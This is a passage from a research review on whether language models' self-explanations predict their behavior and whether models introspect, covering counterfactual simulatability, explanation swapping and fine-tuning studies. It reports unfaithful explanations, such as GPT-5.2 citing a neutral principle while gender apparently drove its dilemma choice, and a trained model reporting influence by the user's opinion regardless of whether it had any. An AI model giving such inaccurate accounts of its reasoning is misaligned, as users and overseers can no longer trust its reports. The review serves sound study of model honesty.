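| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

A fairly small model scored highest. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no such trend among the companies' proprietary models. More reasoning before answering made little difference for the two models in which the researchers varied it. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations helped predictors more than the raw reasoning traces did, although the traces were more than five times as long on average.

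NSG depended far more on the subject than on the model, averaging 42.8 percent across all the models for diabetes and only 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, predictors did worse with explanations from any of the Gemma 3 models than without them, and the 12-billion-parameter version had an NSG of −30.4 percent. Two models also had low scores, 9.4 and 2.9 percent, on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes. Models may be worse at explaining judgments that involve values, but these datasets differ from the medical ones in many other ways.

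### How much can anyone predict?

Even a perfect explanation would not bring NSG to 100 percent if the model answers inconsistently. Suppose a model answers the same question "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" the rest. A predictor who knows this does best by always guessing "yes", and will still be wrong 20 percent of the time.

To see how much inconsistent answers lower the score, Mayne and colleagues asked two models every counterfactual question repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. It would be 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall. A model giving a fully faithful explanation would also mention that it could have answered differently, but the researchers never saw a model do this.

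Explanations might improve predictions partly because any sensible list of reasons, whoever wrote it, makes the original answer seem more settled. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without the explanation wrongly expected the answer to change 17 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, they made this mistake 12 to 20 percent of the time. Someone who sees two patients that differ only in age may assume that age will change the answer. An explanation based on chest pain and test results corrects this assumption, and that is real information if the model does rely on those details.

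The choice of baseline can also change which model seems to explain itself best. A further experiment with the Qwen 3 models used a baseline in which predictors saw only the counterfactual, without the original question or answer. The smallest model, which had the lowest NSG in the main experiment, showed the largest gain over this baseline. It gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so a predictor could learn the pattern from its original answer without needing its reasons.

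### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. They list rates for ten models, including 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition doesn't exclude cases where all five would have guessed wrong without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading.

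In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". A reader would expect it to continue in any dilemma with equal numbers. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It had the car hit the men both times, which suggests that gender, rather than the principle, influenced the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

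The models seem to have left a bias out of their explanations here, but this is only one dilemma. To look for a pattern, the researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when the two cases differed in a particular detail and when they didn't. In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income data, differences in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while differences in sex, race and age had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant details, and saw little sign that the models were hiding social biases.

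The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Across all models, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. High-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern, but the proprietary models' stated confidence seems to have been a better guide to how much an explanation helped than to whether the answer was correct.

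### When people make the predictions

Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation added and guessed again.

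Their accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent after they read its explanations. The NSG was about 5 percent, and with 700 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. Taking a second look might also have helped, even without the explanations. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth wrote the follow-up questions in seven ways, and the effect of explanations varied with the method. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the follow-up added a relevant fact to the original question, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. Questions that changed an assumption were the hardest. For instance, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they have the wrong shape and weight and the ball would damage them. The follow-up asked whether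 they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. On such questions, people were right 36 percent of the time without the explanation and 40 percent with it, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The volunteers also wrote down how they made their guesses. They did best when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly took this to show how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

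Models seemed to benefit much more than people. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 31 points and that of the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 predicted the answers of GPT-4:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
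| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on which it guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct, out of those on which it guessed | 86.0% | 88.1% |

GPT-4.1 gained 15 points with the explanation, but it also guessed on many more questions. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined to guess, it would have been right on about 78 percent of the questions without the explanation and 85 percent with it, a gain of only 7 points. The last row probably understates the benefit, since the extra questions it guessed on may have been harder. Still, we can't compare the 15 points directly with the volunteers' 2 points.

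### Odd behavior in real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used a very different kind of test and found no benefit. The study looked for strange model behavior in real conversations with users. One model read a target model's responses and picked out an unexpected behavior. An investigating model then edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

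In one case, the prompt for Gemma 3 27B contained a short random-number function, randomNum(max, min). Gemma's answer gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake.

To test self-explanations, the researchers asked the target model why it had behaved as it did. A predictor then read the whole conversation, with or without this explanation, and judged whether claims such as "renaming the parameters would change the behavior" were true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. The false claims were plausible because they came from ideas the investigator had thought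 worth testing.

Explanations from two ordinary models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, did not improve the accuracy of any of five predictors, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. Afterward, the models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models named specific causes with confidence and were often wrong. A strong predictor could already judge many claims from the conversation alone, so trusting these explanations could lower its accuracy more.

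A separate test shows how such training can go wrong. Users described a personal conflict, asked whether the writer had behaved badly, and sometimes added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never said that the user's opinion had influenced its verdict. After training, it said so in 84 percent of cases when the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82 percent when it had not. The model seems to have learned to report that the opinion influenced it, but not to tell much better than chance whether it had.

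Earlier research had also found no benefit. *ALMANACS* (2023) tested four explanation methods, including the models' own written explanations, on two small models. Averaged over all topics, none of the methods improved predictions of the models' behavior compared with a control without explanations.

### One model with two results

Both of the larger 2026 studies tested Qwen 3 8B. Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 29.2 percent for its explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement in predictions from them. The model's general ability therefore can't explain the difference, but it reasoned before answering only in Mayne and colleagues' study, and the tests also differed in several ways.

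| | Mayne and colleagues | Hong and Roth, volunteers | Karvonen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model explains | A judgment about a case with listed details | An answer to a factual question | An unexpected behavior in a conversation |
| Counterfactuals | Mostly real cases with one or two details changed | Questions rewritten in seven ways | Prompt edits chosen by an investigating model |
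| What the predictor sees without the explanation | The question and a yes-or-no answer | The question and a yes-or-no answer | The whole conversation |
| Effect of explanations from untrained models | Gain of 3.8 to 10.8 points | Gain of 2 points | No uplift |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may be responsible. In a description of a patient, almost everything that could affect the answer appears in a short list, and most of it is medically relevant, so the model only has to identify which details mattered. Morris and colleagues found that people are also fairly good at this when asked how much they had cared about each listed feature of a home.

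In real conversations, almost any word could be the cause of a model's behavior, and Karvonen and colleagues looked for behavior that seemed surprising. Nisbett and Wilson likewise chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves. One of the new examples resembles their stocking study. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

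A result in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) supports the view that the task matters. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the paper's training method produced a 35-point improvement when researchers planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, but only a 2-point improvement on ordinary benchmark questions. Models can apparently learn to mention one familiar kind of influence without getting much better at explaining their answers in general.

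The choice of counterfactuals may also help explain these results. An explanation can help only if it is relevant to what the counterfactual changes. Chen and colleagues had models write counterfactuals to fit each explanation, which practically guaranteed relevance. Mayne and colleagues kept the cases similar, and when they allowed more details to differ, NSG fell. In a long conversation, a model might correctly name one cause of its behavior while the predictor has to judge the effect of changing something else.

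Predictors in the conversation study may also have needed the explanations less, because they could read the model's full response, which often contains some of its reasons. Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw little more than a "yes" or "no" before they read the explanation.

Stronger predictors also have less to learn from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised the weakest predictor's accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 percent and the strongest predictor's from 79.4 to 84.2 percent. These gains correspond to NSGs of about 34 and 23 percent, so the higher baseline doesn't account for the whole difference. But predictor strength can't explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement from ordinary explanations, because weak predictors didn't benefit from them either.

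Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Researchers could start with the patient descriptions and reorder the details or add an irrelevant remark from the user. If explanations help predict the effect of a patient's age but not the effect of reordering the details, the kind of influence matters more than the format of the test.

### Helpful explanations without self-knowledge

If an explanation improves predictions of a model's behavior, it contains useful information about the model, but the improvement doesn't show where the model got that information. Suppose a model concludes that a patient has heart disease and gives his age and an abnormal heart tracing as reasons. This explanation can help a predictor who didn't realize that the tracing matters, even if the model took its reasons from a general theory of diagnosis or, after answering, selected the details that best support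 its answer.

An explanation can describe the wrong process and still predict well. Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it carried the 1. Someone who believed this would correctly predict that it would answer 94 for 36 plus 58, because carrying the 1 and Haiku's actual method both give the right sum. The explanation wouldn't improve predictions here, since predictors already know how to add, but a false explanation could improve them in a less familiar task. For example, a model's explanation might be that it adds up points for each symptom, when it really compares the patient with similar cases it has learned about. If the two methods usually give the same answer, the false explanation will help predictors. Hong and Roth similarly warn that explanations can improve predictions without faithfully describing how the model decides.

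A model may also have self-knowledge even when its explanations produce a gain of zero. An explanation may be accurate but contain nothing new to the predictor, or it may describe an influence that the counterfactual does not change. *ALMANACS* calls simulatability "a necessary condition for faithful and complete explanations", but an explanation can meet this condition and still produce no gain if the predictor would have guessed correctly without it.

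To test whether a model's explanation contains information that only the model had, researchers have to replace it with one that another model wrote for the same answer and see whether the predictor does worse. Comparing against a baseline without an explanation can't show this.

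## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Researchers can use a second model as the observer by swapping the first model's explanation for one the second model wrote. They can also train a second model on records of the first model's behavior and test whether it predicts that behavior as well as the first model does. As in the studies of people, the results depend on what the observer knows.

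### Swapping explanations

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both read a description of an employee and predicted that the employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined the company, while Claude's listed a low salary, an entry-level job, age and education. Mayne and colleagues then gave the employee more education and more years at the company, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's new answer when they had read that model's own explanation, but got it wrong when they had read the other model's.

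To see how often this happens, the researchers took the best three models from each of five families (series of related models from one company). They replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They also chose predictors from other families, in case models can use their own family's explanations more easily. The table compares the two kinds of explanation by NSG, the share of the possible improvement in predictions that an explanation produces.

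| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage of own explanation (points) | Share of NSG kept after the swap (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

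The last column divides the figure for the other model's explanation by the figure for the model's own. Mayne and colleagues don't report this ratio. For GPT-5, for example, it is 31.7/35.9, or about 0.88. So the other model's explanation was between 88 and 95 percent as useful as the model's own.

The advantage is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval is above zero for every family. When the researchers included all the models in each family, the advantage ranged from 0.8 to 4.4 points.

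These are points of NSG, and the difference in correct predictions is smaller. In the main experiment, predictors without explanations were right about the GPT-5 models roughly 71 percent of the time, so explanations could add at most 29 percentage points. An NSG advantage of 4.3 points is 4.3 percent of that 29, which is about 1.2 percentage points, or 12 more correct predictions in every 1,000. For Gemma 3, the same arithmetic gives about 5 in 1,000.

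The difference is small enough that details of the design could matter. Mayne and colleagues write that the predictors came from outside both models' families, but their formulas exclude only the family of whichever model wrote the explanation. If they followed the formulas, the original and swapped explanations went to slightly different groups of predictors, and some predictors were much more accurate than others.

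### What the swap means for the typical-reasoner hypothesis

According to the typical-reasoner hypothesis, a model explains itself by describing what a person would normally do in its place. Another model that learned the same general theory of what people do from similar text should then write equally useful explanations. In this experiment, the other model's explanations were nearly as useful, so most of the benefit of self-explanations doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

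But the shared 88 to 95 percent could still be faithful, because swapping explanations can detect self-knowledge only where models differ. If two models both rely on chest pain and cite it in their explanations, both explanations are faithful, but swapping them makes no difference. The same problem arose with the woman who remembered being impressed by an applicant's grades and the observer who guessed that she would be.

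The remaining 5 to 12 percent counts against the strictest form of the hypothesis, because explanations from one common theory should be interchangeable. It also counts against the strictest form of the typical-model hypothesis, that models describe what language models normally do. But each model could have its own version of the theory. GPT-5.2 may have learned that new employees tend to quit, while Claude may have learned that badly paid ones do. If each model uses its theory both to judge the employee and to explain the judgment, its explanation will fit its behavior better than the other model's would, even if it has no access to how it reached the judgment. Beauvois and Cambon suggested something similar about the students who memorized facts about a job applicant and later described their own judgments almost perfectly.

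The advantage also varied by subject. It was 4.6 points for the breast cancer cases and 4.0 for heart disease and income, but 0.9 for the moral dilemmas. Explanations barely helped predictors with the dilemmas, so swapping in another model's explanations could not reduce that benefit by much.

### Reasoning traces and matching answers

A model that reasons before it answers can read its reasoning trace when it explains its answer. If the trace mentions that the employee joined six months ago, the model can repeat this, while the outside model has never seen the trace. That would give the model private information but no special access to its own processing, because a researcher could show the trace to anyone.

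The Gemma 3 models write no reasoning traces, so traces can't explain their advantage. But their advantage was the smallest of the five, and traces may have contributed to the other four. Mayne and colleagues checked this by varying how much two models reasoned and swapping each model's explanations for the other's.

| Advantage of own explanation (points of NSG) | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
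| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

Both models had an advantage even without reasoning. Reasoning may help, since Claude's advantage was larger when it reasoned. GPT-5.2's was largest when it didn't reason, though that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 4.5 to 13.2).

But turning off reasoning doesn't remove every written source. The researchers varied whether models gave the answer or the explanation first. A model that explains first can read its explanation before answering, so the explanation works like a short reasoning trace. If GPT-5.2 tends to start its explanations with how long someone has worked at a company, it will probably do so again in the counterfactual case and answer accordingly. A predictor could use the explanation as a sample of how GPT-5.2 argues. Comparing only explanations written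 after the answer would avoid this problem.

Requiring both models to give the same answer may make the swap understate the advantage of a model's own explanations. Without this requirement, the replacement might argue for the opposite answer and mislead the predictor for that reason alone. But the requirement means that the outside explainers agree with the model about the case, so they resemble it in at least one respect. The researchers also had to drop any case in which no outside model agreed, and those are the cases where a model is least typical and its own explanation might matter most.

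In another way, the design makes the comparison too easy for self-explanations. The outside model explained its own answer, and the researchers then presented that explanation as GPT-5.2's. It had no information about how GPT-5.2 had judged other employees. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, it had only a description of the situation, whereas Morris and colleagues' observers saw every choice a person made. A model given a hundred of GPT-5.2's verdicts might have detected how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company and written a better explanation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that is "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior", but to show this they would have to give the outside model a record of that behavior.

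### Training another model on the record

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the observer such a record, but tested predictions rather than explanations. They asked models about their own behavior in hypothetical situations. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They found the correct answer by separately giving the model the unfinished sentence.

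They asked for a property of the response because a model could reproduce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical wording and completing the sentence. Other questions asked whether a number the model gave would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

The main comparison had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 questions about its own behavior, with the correct answers.
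2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's behavior.
3. They asked both models to predict Llama's behavior on kinds of tasks that they had left out of the training. A model that had practiced predicting the second character of its Wikipedia completions, for instance, now had to predict the second character of the next animal in a list.

If Llama had been using only the training examples, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, since it was the more capable model. The researchers repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

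| Model whose behavior they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. For GPT-3.5, the weaker model, the advantage over another model was only 0.8 points.

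More examples would probably not have closed the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples. The models also seemed poor at predicting their own behavior before training. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6 percent of the time, and it was the only model that did even slightly better than always guessing the most common answer.

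A test of probabilities provides stronger evidence. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second letter would be "a" 70 percent of the time and "e" 30 percent. The training examples gave only the most likely answer, so a model could not learn these percentages from them directly. Yet in tests of Llama on lists of animals, training on its own behavior reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training one model on another's behavior reduced it only to 21.3.

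Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behavior does. They took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, with no further training on questions about hypothetical situations. On prompts where this changed the model's behavior, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. If it had been repeating memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behavior.

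The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. Llama might internally produce "Fuji", as if completing the sentence, and then pick out the second letter. Singh and colleagues agree that this would count as privileged access, since nobody can work out the simulated response from the prompt alone. But by simulating itself, the model would learn only what it will do. The tenant could predict which of two flats she would take by imagining the choice, without knowing what made her prefer it.

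The training may have put the outside models at a disadvantage, because the questions addressed GPT-4o as "you" even when the correct answers described Llama. If GPT-4o also tends to simulate itself when asked what it would do, it had to unlearn this before it could predict Llama. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to be enough for that.

### Where the advantage disappeared

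The models failed when asked about longer responses. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. This fits the idea that they simulate themselves, because a model may be able to produce one word internally before it answers, but not a whole story.

Models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. After training on examples of its own behavior, Llama predicted this with 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5 percent accuracy.

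The training did not carry over to most other kinds of self-knowledge either. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, the models improved consistently only on a task that closely resembled the training questions. They did not get clearly better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

Binder and colleagues found an advantage for simple properties of short responses, but none for whether a hint or a challenge would change an answer. Later papers give different but correct descriptions of the study because they refer to different experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the main experiment, in which the fine-tuned model predicted itself better than a model trained on its behavior did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the same experiment in support of what it calls the privileged access hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues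 refer to the experiment with hints and cite the study as finding no privileged access.

The failure with hints is more relevant to self-explanation than the success with second letters. When a model gives reasons for its answer, a user needs to know whether a hint would change that answer. This is a question about causes, like the ones Nisbett and Wilson asked.

### Similar models predict each other

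Different companies built Llama and GPT-4o with different data and methods, so the two differ in much more than which one is predicting itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected that a model may predict another model better the more similar the two are. Since every model is most similar to itself, it would then predict itself best even without special access to itself.

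To test for such access, they compared two ways of finding out what a model knows about English. They measured the probabilities it gave to a grammatical sentence and to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and they asked it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" They checked how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model.

In simplified form, the analysis works like this:

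match(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B)

Here match(A, B) is the correlation between model A's answers and model B's probabilities, and same(A, B) is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. The number c measures any extra benefit of being the same model. In a made-up example, the match is .10 for two models with a similarity of .5 and .18 for two with a similarity of .9. The trend implies a match of .20 at a similarity of 1. If a model's answers match its own probabilities at .20, c is zero, and being the same model adds no benefit beyond similarity. If they match at .30, c is .10, which similarity doesn't explain.

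Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. Some differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. The main analysis used 294 pairs of sentences, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar models, but the researchers found no further advantage when the probabilities were the model's own. If anything, models matched themselves slightly less well than similarity predicted. An experiment in which models chose the better next word gave the same result.

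This is limited evidence against Binder and colleagues' result. Song, Mahowald and Hu did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues had also found that models predicted themselves poorly before training. Even the match between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25, which left little room for an advantage to appear. The questions were also about English rather than the model. A model can judge which sentence is better from what it has learned about grammar, much as Evans described people answering questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world, so there is no particular reason to expect it to draw on its own probabilities.

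The objection still reveals a gap in the earlier design, because Binder and colleagues did not train a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's behavior. If such a model predicted Llama almost as well as Llama predicted itself, we could no longer say that the advantage belonged to Llama alone.

But the twin's success wouldn't show that Llama used only outside information. The twin might predict Llama's response by internally producing its own, which would usually be the same. A person can likewise predict how a friend will react to an applicant by noticing their own reaction. Lindsey interprets the studies similarly. He thinks that models predict themselves better than other models do, because they have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing.

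### Two small models trained on each other's behavior

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues applied Binder and colleagues' design to the unexpected behaviors they had collected from real conversations. A model had to say whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about themselves and on claims about each other, using 23,944 examples each time. They then tested the models on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims about each model.

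For both Qwen and Llama, the outside model did as well as the model trained on its own behavior. All four trained versions came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversations. The trained models seem to have learned nothing about the causes of these behaviors that a capable reader could not work out.

The similarity objection can't explain this result, because the outside model matched the model itself even though the two came from different families. The models' small size might explain it, since Binder and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was too weak to simulate itself. However, according to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same two small models when asking whether a hint had influenced an answer. That finding also contradicts the pattern in Binder and colleagues' hint experiment.

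Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, appearing for some pairs of models and tasks but not others. Or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any private information. That takes little training if every question is about a hint, but conversations about code, comedy and employment law involve many kinds of influence. With about 24,000 examples, both models may still have been learning these general habits, which another model can learn too.

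Training also creates a problem that outside models don't have. The correct answers describe the model as it was before training, but training changes it, so it is partly answering questions about an earlier version of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged. Its predictions did not improve, which suggests that this problem wasn't what limited them.

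Another possible explanation is the length of the responses. A model might have to simulate a response of several paragraphs to work out whether an edit would change its behavior, and Binder and colleagues had already found that their models could not predict properties of long responses.

### What a fair observer has to share

For a fair comparison, an observer needs the same record of behavior as the model it is predicting. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues define introspection by comparison with a model that has all of the original model's training data, but they gave their outside models only examples of its behavior, which they assumed was roughly equivalent. If Llama's earlier training had taught it something about its habits that the examples didn't reveal, GPT-4o had to predict Llama without that information.

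*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models predicted their own behavior on a set of tests better when they saw a record of their past behavior. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at .04 when they had only an abstract description, and at .19 when they also had the record. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behavior from the same records with a correlation of .28. Models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's, which suggests that much of what they learned from the records applied to models in general. By contrast, people who chose between homes described their choices better than observers who had seen every choice.

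The observer also needs to be about as capable as the model it is compared with. Claude Sonnet 4 may be better than many of those models at interpreting a record, in which case its lead doesn't show that they have no private information. A model could also beat a weak observer just by reasoning better, which wouldn't show that it has private information. Testing each pair of models in both directions, as Binder and colleagues did, deals with much of this problem. Even then, Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition of introspection for AI requires that no outsider could do as well with the same amount of computation. Beating one observer doesn't show that.

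It is harder to choose how similar the observer should be to the model. A very different observer has to learn from examples what the model does automatically, such as finishing a sentence in its own way. But an exact copy would make the same predictions as the model, so the comparison would always end in a tie, whatever access the model had to itself. Researchers could instead train a range of observers on the same record, from nearly identical models to models from other companies, and measure how accuracy rises with similarity. If the model predicted itself much more accurately than that trend suggests, the advantage would be hard to attribute to resemblance. If its accuracy lay on the trend, it might still be using its own internal processing, but nearly identical models would be almost as good a source of information about its behavior.

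## Reports of facts no general theory could supply

If a researcher sets a property of a model at random, knowing how people or models usually behave won't help the model report it. Several groups have therefore given models arbitrary properties, or altered their internal activity directly, and asked the models to report the property or the change. An accurate report must come from something other than a general theory, though not necessarily from introspection.

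### Macbeth chooses a condo

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the research on people choosing homes to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 imaginary decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each decision-maker's options differed in the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute.

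Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −80 and quiet a weight of +50, and is choosing between two condos that are otherwise equal. The small, noisy one scores 0.1 for area and 0.2 for quiet, so its total is −8 + 10 = 2. The large, quiet one scores 0.9 and 0.8, so its total is −72 + 40 = −32. Macbeth therefore takes the small, noisy one, though anyone who knows only what most buyers want would predict that he'd take the large, quiet one.

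The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, without ever stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. The calculated weights correlated at .84 and .87 with the random weights, so the models had mostly learned to choose as intended.

Next, the researchers asked the models to imagine making more of these choices and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Each choice and each report was in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't infer the weights by reading its own choices. In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated this.

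| Correlation of reported weights with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, guesses by the original models | .10 | −.01 |
| Random weights, after learning the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random weights, after training in self-report | .74 | .75 |
| Existing preferences, before training in self-report | .46 | .40 |
| Existing preferences, after training in self-report | .71 | .70 |

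The original models had never seen the choices, so they served as observers with only general knowledge, and their guesses were nearly useless. The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had no training examples for these, so their choices reflected their existing assumptions.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that people's reports about homes were similarly accurate. But knowing what most people want can raise a person's score for homes, whereas it doesn't help a model with random weights.

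### Did the models remember the examples?

Keeping the conversations separate rules out only the most direct kind of self-perception. The models could still have inferred Macbeth's tastes from training examples they remembered, much as Bem's husband infers his taste for brown bread. Each example asked the model to imagine being Macbeth and then stated the choice. Someone with no access to how Macbeth decides could read 50 such examples and work out that he avoids large condos. The model may also have drawn this conclusion during training and later repeated it as a stored fact.

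Plunkett and colleagues say that the models could not have inferred the weights from their own behavior, but this applies only to behavior visible in the conversation. They suggest that fine-tuning the models to use the weights may have taught them to report the weights as a side effect, and they don't claim that the models introspected. Singh and colleagues distinguish such stored self-knowledge from monitoring a decision as it happens.

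The results for existing preferences don't settle this. The models had no examples of Jean Valjean's choices to remember, but a model that picks cereals by common sense can also describe its preferences by common sense. The random weights rule out general knowledge, but the models could have reported them from remembered examples. Some of the improvement after training could also have come from learning to use the scale. A model that takes the question to be about importance might report +60 for an attribute it weights at −60, and it would only have to learn to add the minus sign.

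The models learn the weights imperfectly, which could allow a better test. Suppose the training choices imply that Macbeth gives quiet a weight of 50, but the fine-tuned model chooses as if the weight were 30. If the model infers the weight from remembered examples, it should report about 50. If it draws on how it now chooses, it should report about 30. With hundreds of attributes, researchers could see which set of weights the reports match more closely.

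Research on risk suggests that choices and reports can share an internal source. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Lindsey reports that Wang and colleagues got the same result by training only a single pattern, which they added to the model's activity. That pattern must have influenced both the choices and the self-description. But if the pattern simply represented risk, it could have made the model mention risk without the model detecting anything about itself.

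### Training models to describe their own activity

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked about facts that are even harder to guess. They trained "explainer" models to answer three kinds of questions about the inside of a target model:

- What kind of text activates a certain feature? For example, a feature that is active for Tokyo, New York and Paris might represent city names.
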